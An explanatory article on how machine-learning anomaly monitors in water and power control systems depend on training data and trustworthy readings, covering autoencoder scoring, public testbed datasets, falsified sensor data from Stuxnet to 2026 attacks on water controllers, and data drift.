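# How machine-learning security monitors in critical infrastructure depend on training data and trustworthy inputs

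## How a machine-learning monitor watches a plant

Water works, power stations and pipelines run on industrial control systems, which are the sensors, controllers, networks and software that operate a physical process. Engineers call the computing equipment in these systems operational technology (OT) to distinguish it from office IT, because an OT error can open a valve or stop a pump. Operators increasingly add machine-learning monitors, which search a plant's data for attacks or abnormal behaviour and raise alarms. A monitor relies entirely on data that other equipment has measured, sent and stored, and it checks that data using a model fitted to older data of the same kind.

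### From the tank to the alarm

The Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a small working treatment plant built for security research. It filters about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages, starting from a tank of raw water. The tank has a level sensor named LIT-101, a flow meter and a motorised valve on the inlet, and a pump that sends the water to the second stage (Goh, Adepu and colleagues, 2017, *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*).

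The sensor measures the water level and sends the value to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves or breakers. If the tank is too full, the PLC shuts the inlet valve; the level falls, the sensor reports the new level, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this cycle a control loop, and devices that act on the process, such as valves, are called actuators. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, gives cycle times ranging from milliseconds to minutes.

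The controller sends the reading over a second network to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software, which collects data from all the controllers and shows it to operators. In a widely spread system such as a pipeline, the software may collect values from each site only every 5 or 60 seconds, intervals NIST gives as examples. The values then go into the historian, the database that stores a plant's past readings. SWaT's historian logs every sensor and actuator once a second.

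The monitor is often at the end of this chain. *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems* (Raman, Ahmed and Mathur, 2021) describes detectors that take their input from the historian. By then the tank-level reading has passed through a sensor, a controller and two sets of software, and a fault or an intruder could have changed it on the way. Even without an intruder, lost packets and delays leave gaps and glitches in the record, so Raman and colleagues placed a small program between the historian and the detector to discard invalid data.

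A monitor of this kind also misses anything that happens between two records. Goh and colleagues chose to log data every second because they assumed that no significant attack on SWaT could take less than a second.

### Network traffic and process readings

Some monitors watch which devices send messages on the plant's network, how often, and in what form. Others watch process readings such as levels, flows, pressures and valve positions. *Sherlock* (2025), which introduces a dataset for power-grid monitoring, shows why the difference matters. In its example, an attacker has tampered with a remote unit at a substation so that it confirms commands but does not carry them out. The traffic looks ordinary, but the electrical readings do not change in response to the commands. By contrast, an unknown device that joins the network may show up in the traffic before it affects the process. Another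 type of monitor runs on the devices themselves and may catch altered firmware even earlier.

*Poster: Towards Selecting Threat Appropriate Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Lenz, Weidmann and Henze, 2026) compared two traffic monitors and two process monitors on recordings from a water distribution testbed, scoring how well each recognised the attacks from 0 to 1. When the attack flooded the network with messages, a monitor of packet timing scored 0.87, while GeCo, which learns relations between process readings, scored 0.55. When the attack deprived operators of their view of the process, GeCo scored 0.77 and the timing monitor 0.12. GeCo had the best overall score (0.62), so an operator who chose by that figure alone would have picked a monitor that was worse than the timing monitor at recognising floods.

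The test covers only a handful of attacks, whose labels partly overlap, and its measure does not count false alarms. The gaps are still wide, clearly because a flood of messages can leave the water undisturbed and a pump can break without affecting the messages.

### Learning from attacks or from normal operation

A classifier learns from labelled examples of normal operation and attacks, while an anomaly detector learns only from normal data and flags departures from it.

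Raman and colleagues tried both on SWaT. Their classifier, a neural network trained on labelled attacks, caught more than 99.93 percent of the attacks it had examples of and raised no false alarms, but it could not detect new kinds of attack. More examples would help only partly, since nobody can stage an attack on every combination of components in a plant. Woo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *System-Aware Contextual Digital Twin for ICS Anomaly Diagnosis*, add that labelled attack data is extremely scarce and goes out of date as attackers change their methods. By contrast, the historian records normal data every second, and industrial processes are repetitive enough for a model to learn from it. Most research on process monitors therefore uses anomaly detectors.

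Anomaly detectors flag unfamiliar behaviour, but much of it is harmless. Raman and colleagues tested four standard detectors on SWaT data and found that between 35 and 64 percent of the alerts were false. They got much better results with a model that predicts each sensor's next value from its own past and adds up the prediction errors over time. It caught about 99.9 percent of anomalies in the flow meters and level sensors, with no false alarms. But they found that it missed stealthy attacks because it models one sensor at a time and has no information about how the parts of the plant interact. It also works only for continuous quantities, not for a pump that is either on or off.

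Those interactions matter because the same reading can be normal or alarming depending on what the actuators are doing. A falling tank level is expected when the inlet valve is shut and the pump is running, but if the pump is off, it may mean a leak or a false reading. A detector that analyzes all the readings together can in principle recognize the difference, but Woo and colleagues object that many such detectors do not explicitly represent the actuators' role and so give operators little idea why an alarm went off.

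### How an autoencoder scores a reading

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. Engineers train it on normal readings until the rebuilt values are close to the originals. Ideally, it then makes larger errors when rebuilding combinations of readings that don't occur in normal operation. The size of the error is the anomaly score.

Sensor readings first need a common scale. Otherwise, a level in millimetres could outweigh a flow in cubic metres per hour just because its numbers are larger. Usually, each sensor's lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If a tank's level ranged from 500 to 1,100 mm during training, a level of 800 mm becomes 0.50.

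The usual score is the mean squared reconstruction error. For n sensors with readings x₁ to xₙ and rebuilt values y₁ to yₙ, it is

MSE = [(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²] / n

For example, three sensors measure inflow, outflow and tank level. Their readings are (0.60, 0.40, 0.50), and the autoencoder rebuilds them as (0.58, 0.43, 0.50). The squared differences are 0.0004, 0.0009 and 0, and the score is their mean, about 0.00043. The monitor raises an alarm only when the score exceeds a threshold, in this case 0.002, so it raises no alarm here.

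Suppose the level reading changes to 0.20 while the flow readings stay the same. In the training data, these flows always came with a level near 0.50, so the network rebuilds the level as 0.50. (In a real network, the change would also slightly disturb the two rebuilt flows.) The level alone now contributes 0.30² / 3 = 0.03. This raises the score to about 0.0304, roughly fifteen times the threshold, so the alarm goes off.

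A smaller discrepancy would have passed, because with these numbers the level can differ from its rebuilt value by almost 0.07, or about 41 mm in the tank above, before the score reaches 0.002. The score also depends on the number of sensors. Averaged over 51 readings instead of three, the wrong level in the example would add only about 0.0018, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. Raman and colleagues found that six autoencoders, one for each stage of SWaT, outperformed a single one for the whole plant. They attribute this to the close relations among sensors within a stage, but averaging over fewer sensors may also have helped.

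Many monitors score a stretch of time rather than a single moment. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study on simulated jet-engine data, averages the squared differences between actual and reconstructed readings over every sensor and time step in a sliding window. It sets the threshold at the mean error on healthy training data plus a multiple of the standard deviation (for instance, 2.5 times). A larger multiple gives fewer false alarms but more missed faults.

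Other designers set the threshold differently. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Energy Communities* (2025) puts it at the 95th percentile of the training errors, so 5 percent of the normal training samples lie above it. In a plant that logs once a second, that rate would flag 4,320 readings on an ordinary day. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) instead tries a range of thresholds on a separate validation set and keeps the one that best balances missed attacks against false alarms. This is a more direct way to get a useful monitor, but it needs labelled attacks, even if the detector itself was trained only on normal data.

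Not every score above the threshold has to reach an operator. Raman and colleagues held back an alert until the discrepancy had lasted for a set time and treated anything shorter as noise, so operators would learn of a real problem later.

### False alarms, missed attacks and F1

A monitor can be wrong in two ways. It raises a false alarm when it flags normal operation, and it misses an attack when it leaves attack readings unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged readings that really belong to an attack, so false alarms lower it. Recall is the share of attack readings that the monitor flags, so misses lower it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

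F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a recording contains 1,000 attack readings, and a monitor flags 800 of them along with 400 normal readings. Its recall is 0.80, its precision is 800 / 1,200, or about 0.67, and its F1 is about 0.73. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two, which keeps a monitor from getting a high F1 by flagging nearly everything. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that did something like this on SWaT. It flagged 92 percent of the attack readings, but only 11 percent of its flags were correct, and its F1 was 0.20.

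A detector can have a fairly high F1 and still miss many attack readings. In the same tests, with clean training data, Isolation Forest reached an F1 of 0.73 but missed about 42 percent of attack readings. The best detector, an autoencoder that reads windows of 30 time steps, reached 0.88 and missed 20 percent. An operator who is more worried about an overflowing tank than an unnecessary inspection would want to see the recall as well.

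A method's false-alarm rate also depends on its threshold and test data. Ozbek and colleagues' tests included the same four methods that Raman and colleagues had tried on SWaT. The newer scores imply that only about 1 to 6 percent of flagged readings were false, compared with 35 to 64 percent of alerts in the older tests. The two groups used different set-ups, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But Ozbek and colleagues chose each threshold on labelled data that included attacks, which probably explains part of the gap.

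### Four public datasets

Plant owners rarely publish their readings, especially those taken during an attack, so researchers mostly use public datasets from testbeds and simulations. Four of these datasets appear often in the research.

| Dataset | System | Values per record | Normal data | Data with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Small working water treatment plant | 51 | 7 days | 4 days, 36 or 41 attacks |
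| WADI | Water distribution testbed | 123 | 14 days | 2 days, 15 attacks |
| BATADAL | Simulated water network of a town | 43 | 365 days | Two sets with 7 attacks each |
| HAI (version 23.05) | Boiler, turbine and water rigs linked to simulated power generation | 86 | 249 hours | 79 hours, 52 attacks |

The original SWaT recording, from 2015, holds 946,722 records, one per second. *DAICS* (2020) divides the 51 values in each record into 25 sensor readings and 26 actuator states. Goh and colleagues count 36 attacks, while the university's page, SUTD's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, lists 41. In one attack, the team switched off the pump and held the reported tank level at 700 mm for 12 minutes to make the tank overflow. The readings took nearly two hours to settle.

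WADI comes from the same research centre. According to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*, the plant was unstable for parts of the run, and a corrected release in 2019 left those readings out. Descriptions of this dataset also vary slightly. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists 127 sensors instead of 123. It also reports that attack readings make up 12 percent of the SWaT test data and 6 percent of WADI's.

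BATADAL began as a competition, described in *Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018). The organisers simulated a water network based on a real town's, with 429 pipes, seven tanks, 11 pumps and nine controllers, and gave the contestants hourly records. The first training set covers a year of normal operation, far longer than anything from the testbeds. The second, which is about six months long according to SUTD's *BATtle of Attack Detection Algorithms (BATADAL)*, contains seven attacks, only one of which the organisers fully labelled. They kept seven more attacks for the final test.

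HAI, a dataset from a South Korean research institute, has grown through several versions. The first had 59 values per record and 38 attacks, according to icsdataset's *HAI (HIL-based Augmented ICS) Security Dataset* (2020). The developers later made the attacks harder to find, and they estimate from the baseline scores in their two public contests that the 2022 version is about four times as difficult as the one before.

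### Three sets of data

A working monitor relies on training data, data for setting the threshold, and live readings. Ozbek and colleagues split the SWaT records into three matching parts. For most of their detectors, they set aside 70 percent of the records for training and used only the normal ones among them. They used another 15 percent, with attacks labelled, to set the threshold, and the last 15 percent in place of live readings.

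Bad data in any of the three data sets can prevent the alarm in the tank example. If the training data had contained many records with the same flows and a level of 0.20, the network might have learned to rebuild 0.20 as 0.20, and the error would have been close to zero. If the data used for the threshold had been full of large errors mistaken for normal, the threshold might have been set at 0.04, and a score of 0.0304 would not have raised an alarm. If the tank had drained to 0.20 while the live reading still showed 0.50, the score would have stayed at 0.00043. A historian database can supply all three sets, so corrupting it can affect the model, its threshold and its live input together.

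## Where readings can be falsified between sensor and monitor

An attacker can falsify a tank-level reading at the sensor, in the controller, on the link to the SCADA software, in the historian or on the operator's display. The location determines which people and systems receive the false value, as the table shows for a plant whose monitor reads from the historian.

| Where the attacker changes the value | Controller's program | Operator's display | Historian and monitor |
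|---|---|---|---|
| At the sensor or on its wiring | False | False | False |
| In the controller, before its program reads the value | False | False | False |
| In the controller, after its program has used the value | True | False | False |
| On the link to SCADA | True | False | False |
| In the historian | True | True | False |
| On the operator's display only | True | False | True |

### False readings that change the process

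Suppose the controller shuts the tank's inlet valve when the level reaches 800 mm, and an attacker holds the sensor's signal at 600 mm. The controller leaves the valve open and the tank overflows, while the display, the historian and the monitor all receive 600 mm. A signal held above 800 mm would keep the valve shut while the pump empties the tank. The false reading both causes the damage and helps to hide it, so the attacker does not need to change the controller's program or send it a command.

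Falsifying a tank's level reading so that it stays constant does not completely hide a rising water level. The inlet flow meter still reports water coming in, which does not fit a constant level, and a detector that analyzes the readings together may notice the mismatch. The attacker would then have to falsify the flow reading too, and perhaps other related readings. Experiments on public datasets have measured how much an attacker must control to keep the anomaly score low.

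An attacker who can rewrite the controller's program can do more, because that program both commands the valve and reports the level. The rewritten program can open the valve at the wrong time and send the SCADA software whatever level the attacker chooses.

### False readings that deceive only those who watch

If the attacker changes the reading on its way from the controller to the SCADA software, the controller still has the true level and still shuts the valve at 800 mm. The operators, the historian and the monitor receive a false level, but the tank does not overflow. The false level can still affect the process indirectly. An operator might respond to a low reading by opening a valve by hand, and in some plants the SCADA software sends the controller new targets based on the readings it collects. Otherwise, an attacker would falsify readings here mainly to hide something else, such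 as a harmful command. The link also carries commands, so an attacker who can change readings on it may be able to send the harmful command too.

An attacker who changes a reading in the historian leaves the live screens in the control room correct, but the monitor gets the false value, and so does any model that engineers later train on those records. The attacker can also alter readings from months ago, too late for any live alarm to catch the change.

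When an attacker changes only the operators' display, the monitor still receives the true readings and can raise an alarm. Operators then have to decide whether to believe the alarm or a display that looks normal. If the monitor often raises false alarms, they might well believe the display.

A monitor connected directly to the sensors' signals would get the true level even if an attacker had falsified everything from the controller onwards, but a false signal from the sensor itself would still give it a wrong reading.

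### Why field devices accept false data

Many sensors send their measurement as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps (mA). If 4 mA stands for an empty tank and 20 mA for a level of 1,200 mm, then 12 mA means 600 mm. The controller measures only the current and has no way to identify its source.

Digital messages are often no harder to falsify. Engineers designed many industrial protocols for private wiring that outsiders could not reach, so a message contains an address and a value but no proof of who sent it. Newer protocols can add that proof, but plants keep their equipment for decades, and replacing a working controller can mean stopping the process.

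Remote access has since connected many of these devices to outside networks. In 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into controllers at US water facilities. According to the joint advisory *IRGC Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023), the controllers were open to the internet and still had their default passwords. Owners may not know a device is exposed. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in July that operators, vendors and contractors had installed cellular modems that may be missing from a utility's records and routine security scans.

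### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, attacked the controllers of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It was designed to reprogram the controllers and hide the changes from the operators (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011).

The engineer Ralph Langner analyzed how an early version of Stuxnet hid its attack (Langner, 2013, *To Kill a Centrifuge*). The malicious code sat inside the controller, between the electrical inputs and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop for as long as the attack lasted. The legitimate program kept running on the recorded values, and the control room's screens showed them too. *Communications of the ACM* lists pressures, temperatures and rotor speeds among the data that Stuxnet replayed.

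The plant's control program, its operators and any alarm software that used the controller's data therefore received the recording instead of live readings. These accounts do not describe a machine-learning monitor at Natanz, but one that read the same data would have received the recording too. A model that scores each moment separately would probably have flagged nothing, because every replayed value came from normal operation. Real readings contain noise that does not repeat exactly, so a simple check for a pattern recurring every 21 seconds might have worked better.

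### The 2026 campaign against water and energy controllers

On April 7, 2026, the FBI, CISA and other US agencies issued joint advisory AA26-097A, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. They warned that Iranian-affiliated attackers had been disrupting controllers since at least March in several sectors, including water, energy and local government. The attackers rented servers, installed the manufacturers' own programming software on them, and used it to connect to controllers over the internet.

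The first version of the advisory reported that the attackers had copied project files, which contain a controller's program and settings, and had manipulated data on operators' displays. By the July 22 update, the FBI and CISA had also found that the attackers modified and deleted parts of the programs. At one site, the altered program still ran the equipment downstream but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. The changes also disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without warning its operators.

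The advisory does not mention a machine-learning monitor at any of the affected sites, or say which values the attackers falsified and whether they changed only the screens or also the data behind them. A monitor reading from the historian would still have had true readings if only the screens were changed, and it could have partly replaced the disabled alarms. If the attackers changed the data too, the monitor's readings could have been as false as those the operators saw.

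On the day the first version of the advisory came out, the US Environmental Protection Agency listed "software-based mechanical sensor tampering" among the disruptions that organizations had reported (EPA, 2026). The agency did not explain the phrase, and the advisory does not use it. The attackers may have falsified readings, or they may only have changed the sensors' settings.

Even with true readings, a process monitor would have been slow to detect some of these changes, because disabling an alarm, for instance, does not alter any reading until the process leaves its safe range. The FBI, CISA and other agencies recommend comparing the program on each controller with a known-good copy, which can reveal the change earlier. They also advise watching network traffic for commands that modify a program or change a controller's operating mode.

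A traffic monitor might also have had trouble detecting the attack. The attackers probably used standard engineering software, so their traffic could resemble authorized work, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). But a connection from an unfamiliar foreign server should stand out at a small utility whose engineers always connect from the same few laptops.

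IntelFusions was summarizing *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Published on November 30, it describes attacks by CyberAv3ngers on water, wastewater and energy organizations in the UK as well as the US. It finds that the group has moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The report cites CISA for the altered safety logic, so it does not independently confirm the advisory on that point.

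The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) reports that Unit 42 followed the group's change of methods from February 2025 to August 2026. The advisory also lists several internet addresses that the attackers used from January 2025. A utility whose controllers were exposed during those months has reason to check its historian's records before training a monitor on them, although this evidence does not prove that the attackers altered any readings that early.

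### The water incidents of July 2026

Minnesota's IT agency reported a coordinated attack on more than 30 community water systems on July 26 and 27, but knew of no city asking residents to change how they used their drinking water (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose 'coordinated cyberattack'*). By July 30, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026).

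The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and set new passwords, which cut operators off from their equipment. They had to turn password protection on, which suggests that some controllers had been running without it. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, and others had flooding. CISA also reported boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The damage depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation.

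CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted in July, most often through a controller connected directly to a cellular modem (SecureWorld, 2026, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*). Not all of these systems were necessarily disrupted.

National Rural Water Association and CISA's *Recent Cyber Attacks on U.S. Water Systems* noted that the attacks coincided with the Iranian-affiliated campaign, but that federal investigators had not yet attributed them. In December, Geller's (2026) *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* described the group in Unit 42's report as the hackers behind earlier attacks on US water utilities.

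These incidents would mostly have left a monitor with missing readings. Depending on how the SCADA software handles a lost connection, the historian may record a gap or keep repeating the last value it received. A gap is easy to notice if someone has set an alarm for it, but a monitor that discards invalid data will have nothing to score and may raise no alert. A repeated value is more dangerous. If the last reading was 700 mm, the record could show a steady 700 mm while the tank drains, much as it would if an attacker had falsified the readings.

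At least one organization also found altered project files after its staff noticed differences between the programs at several sites. Neither the alert from the FBI and EPA nor the one from CISA mentions a machine-learning monitor.

### Machine-learning monitors at working plants

None of these accounts, from Stuxnet to the 2026 attacks, describes anyone poisoning or evading a machine-learning monitor at a working plant. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened. The official accounts of the 2026 attacks do not state whether any victim had such a monitor, and operators might never learn of an attack that their monitor missed.

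The attackers of 2026 also had easier options, since someone who can reach a controller over the internet and disable its alarms has little need to learn which readings a model classifies as normal. That could change as utilities take their controllers off the internet and install more monitors. For now, the measurements of how well poisoning and concealment work come from testbeds, simulations and recorded data.

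## What the training data must contain

A monitor can fail without any attacker if its training data omits part of normal operation, has wrong labels, or describes a plant that has since changed. It will usually raise false alarms, but it can also miss real problems. For instance, if engineers label a faulty period as normal, the monitor learns to treat that fault as normal.

### Every normal state of the plant

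The basic requirement is that the training data contain every state the monitor will encounter later and the transitions between those states, according to Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*. For a water tank, that means filling, draining and standing still, and also the few seconds after a pump starts, before the flow settles.

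Ahmed, Raman and Mathur point out in *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* that SWaT's best-known recording covers only one of the plant's operating modes and leaves out several backup pumps. A detector trained on it would probably raise an alarm when a backup pump took over, while the operators were already dealing with a failed pump. False alarms could also occur on a power grid that runs differently on public holidays if the training data came only from working days.

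The training data must also cover changes in the quality of the incoming water. Ahmed and colleagues built a model of a pH sensor that predicted the training readings accurately. In the live plant its errors looked completely different, mainly because the pH of the raw water had changed. The change would not have affected a level sensor's readings, because a tank fills the same way whatever the quality of the water.

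*A Statistical Analysis Framework for ICS Process Datasets* (Turrin, Erba and colleagues, 2020) checks coverage by comparing system states, each defined as the combination of all actuator positions at one moment. Even with only two positions each, SWaT's 26 actuators could form about 67 million combinations, though the control logic rules out nearly all of them. Only 53 percent of the states in SWaT's 2015 attack recording also occur in the week of normal data recorded before it, compared with 83 percent for WADI and 97 percent for the simulated BATADAL network. The attacks themselves may have caused some of the unfamiliar states, so these figures probably understate how well the training data covers normal operation.

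Even a state that appears in the training data may be too rare for the model to learn. A plant spends most of its time in a few steady modes. If it starts up once a week and takes ten minutes, startup accounts for 600 of the week's 604,800 one-second records, or 0.1 percent. Learning to reconstruct those records well barely lowers the average error that a network is trained to minimise. For this reason, the detector in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) sorts normal records into clusters of similar behaviour and compares each reading with the nearest cluster, however rare that cluster is. The best fit used 22 clusters for WADI, 24 for HAI and 25 for SWaT, but the clusters overlap a good deal in WADI and HAI, so the counts are only a rough guide to the number of operating modes.

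### Enough history

A short recording can miss many of a system's actuator states. According to Turrin and colleagues, the 14 days of normal data in the WADI dataset contain about 1,900 actuator states, and the two-day attack recording contains only a quarter of them. Two weeks was also too short, since about 17 percent of the states in the attack recording did not appear in the normal data.

The recording has to be longer than the slowest cycle that the monitor should treat as normal, so the right length varies by plant. SWaT's seven days include one weekend and no change of season. BATADAL's simulated year includes each season only once, so it cannot show how much one winter differs from the next. Waiting for rare events is inefficient, so engineers may do better to run the backup pumps deliberately while the historian is logging.

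### Correct labels and timestamps

Anomaly detectors need fewer labels than classifiers, but someone still has to decide which records count as normal. The period after a disturbance is hard to label. Turrin and colleagues observed that SWaT stays unstable long after an attack, although the dataset labels those records as normal. Flagging them in a test therefore counts as a false alarm, and training on them teaches a detector to treat a disturbed plant as normal. They suggest resetting the plant after each attack or adding a third label for unstable periods. Repairs and ordinary faults can leave similar unstable periods in a working plant's historian.

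Researchers have documented labelling errors in particular detail for CICIDS2017, a widely used dataset of more than 2.8 million network connections. Its traffic imitates that of ordinary computer users, and Dehlaghi-Ghadim, Moghadam and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection Dataset for Industrial Control Systems*, consider it unsuitable for industrial networks, whose traffic follows different patterns. However, similar labelling errors could occur in any dataset, including industrial ones.

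The dataset's creators labelled traffic by address and time, so every connection between an attacking machine and its victim during an attack counted as part of that attack. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, found that the published attack times were imprecise and that many of the labelled connections contained no attack. For example, infected machines in a simulated botnet kept trying to contact the machine that controlled them, which rejected two out of three attempts. The software that divided the traffic into connections also cut many of them off too early. The leftover fragments made up 25.9 percent of the dataset and carried the same labels as real connections. One of the attack tools was also faulty and asked the target server to close connections that the tool was supposed to hold open.

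Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20 percent of the CICIDS2017 dataset and tested a standard classifier before and after. Its recall on botnet traffic rose from 0.45 to 0.99. With the old labels, the classifier had learned to recognise failed connections rather than the botnet. Botnet traffic is less than a thousandth of the data, so the average F1 over all classes was 0.99 both times and did not reveal the problem. The corrections also changed the test labels, so part of the improvement comes from a fairer test. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances* describes further flaws in the labels and in the captured packets, and adds that practitioners rarely verify labels.

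Wrong timestamps can cause correct labels to be applied to the wrong data. If a maintenance log's clock is ten minutes behind the historian's, an engineer who uses the log to delete an hour of maintenance from the training data will remove ten minutes of normal operation and leave in the last ten minutes of maintenance.

The time between records also matters. When Ahmed and colleagues ran their detectors on SWaT, the sampling rate varied with the load on the server that collected the data, and the detectors did not perform as expected. If a tank's level rises 1 mm per second and the detector was trained on one record per second, a three-second gap between records makes the steady rise look like a sudden jump of 3 mm.

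### Working, calibrated sensors

The calibration of SWaT's chemical sensors slipped between the week of normal data and the attack recording, moving their baselines by up to 18 times the standard deviation of their normal readings. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to chemicals running out and deposits building up on the probes, not to the attacks. For a pH probe whose readings normally have a standard deviation of 0.02, a shift of that size would be 0.36. If an autoencoder still reconstructs the old baseline, the squared error is 324 times the sensor's normal variance, enough to mask real attacks on other equipment.

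With the chemical sensors included, Nijsse and colleagues' detector had an F1 of 0.27, and only 16 percent of its flags were correct. F1 rose to 0.756 after they removed those sensors and repaired a fault in the scaling step. The fault affected six actuators that never moved in the training data. The software divided their values by a spread of almost zero, so any later movement would have produced an enormous number. Because they made both changes together, the scores do not show how much the sensors alone had lowered F1.

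Leaving out a drifting sensor is the quickest remedy, but then the monitor no longer checks what that sensor measured. In this case, it could no longer directly check the chemical dosing, which an attacker might well want to change. Recalibrating the probes and recording new training data take longer but keep the probes in use.

Some sensors record nothing. Nijsse and colleagues dropped four empty WADI channels, and Turrin and colleagues discarded the first eight hours of a 2020 SWaT recording for the same reason. Nijsse and colleagues filled short gaps in WADI from neighbouring records, but filling longer gaps this way would train the detector on values that no sensor measured.

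### Measuring how far two recordings differ

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (K-S) statistic measures how much a sensor's readings have changed between two recordings. For any level x, let F₁(x) be the share of old readings at or below x, and F₂(x) the same share for the new readings. These are the cumulative distributions, and the statistic is the largest gap between them:

K-S = maximum over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

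It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for readings that do not overlap. Suppose the old tank levels are 800, 850, 900, 950 and 1,000 mm, and the new ones are 300, 500, 700, 900 and 1,000 mm.

| Level (mm) | Share of old readings at or below it | Share of new readings at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 700 | 0 | 0.6 | **0.6** |
| 800 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
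| 850 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 900 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 950 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The largest gap is at 700 mm. Three of the five new readings are at or below that level and none of the old ones are, so the K-S statistic is 0.6.

Kravchik and Shabtai applied this idea to SWaT's training and test data. They found the plain K-S statistic too sensitive for sensors whose readings barely vary. If a scaled reading lies between 0.500 and 0.501 in the training data and between 0.503 and 0.504 in the test data, the statistic is 1, although the change is tiny. They therefore used the area between the two cumulative curves, which is 0.003 in this case.

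By that measure, the level sensor on SWaT's first tank behaved much the same in both recordings, and one chemical sensor had shifted only slightly. Many other features, including a second chemical sensor, differed greatly. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that such features would cause many false alarms and had to be left out of the model. They also removed 12 unstable features from WADI. In BATADAL, all features but one were stable.

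They chose which features to drop by looking at the test data, which an operator setting up a monitor does not have yet. They suggest that operators instead compare the first half of the training data with the second, then repeat the check while the monitor is running.

Turrin and colleagues made a similar comparison with the attack records removed. They counted a sensor as stable if its K-S statistic was below 0.20 and it passed a significance test. They repeated the comparison using only moments when the actuators were in the same positions, and averaged the result over all the positions the two recordings shared.

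| Dataset (original release) | Stable sensors overall | Stable sensors with matching actuator positions |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| WADI | 69 of 84 | 18 of 84 |
| BATADAL | 30 of 31 | 10 of 31 |

The last column is more worrying for a detector that relies on relations between readings. A tank could pass the first test because it spends the same share of each day at every level as before, even if a different set of pumps is now running when it fills. However, the average gives every state equal weight, whether it lasted seconds or hours, which probably makes the problem look worse than it is.

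### Drift on a live testbed

Accurate training data will slowly go out of date. Raman and colleagues ran the detector AICrit on the live SWaT plant in 2020, using a model trained on data from 2015. In the old data, the level in one tank stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm. By 2020 the operators were letting it fall to 250 mm. This was acceptable, but AICrit raised alarms. Ahmed and colleagues warn that changing such limits, for example to save electricity, can make a trained model useless.

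Equipment also ages. In 2015, the inlet valve on SWaT's first tank took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close, and AICrit had learned how the inflow should respond. Five years later the valve took 12 to 15 seconds, and the delay set off false alarms. There was no attack, but a maintenance team would probably want to know that the valve had become so slow. Raman and colleagues recommend a separate mechanism to track such wear and report it to operators.

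Changes in how a plant records its data can look like changes in the plant itself. Turrin and colleagues found that less than 0.01 percent of actuator states matched between SWaT's normal recordings from 2015 and 2017. They attribute this to a new code for actuator positions, so the mismatch is weak evidence that the pumps and valves behaved differently. But only two of 25 sensors were stable between those recordings, and none were stable between 2015 and 2020.

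A threshold can fail even sooner. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds so that only 1 percent of SWaT's normal training readings exceeded them. On the later test recording, four of the five detectors flagged between 78.3 and 80.3 percent of normal readings. At one reading per second, that would be more than 67,000 false flags a day. The fifth detector, GeCo, flagged 1.3 percent. The drifting chemical sensors are an obvious possible cause, but the measurement does not confirm this.

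Frequent updates helped only some of the time. Shi and colleagues left each model unchanged but recalculated every hour what counted as a normal error. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random attack reading scores higher than a random normal one (0.5 is no better than guessing). The average AUC over 15 combinations of detector and dataset was 0.751 without updates and 0.759 with them. Three detectors on WADI gained between 0.20 and 0.34, but GeCo on SWaT, which had been working well, lost 0.37.

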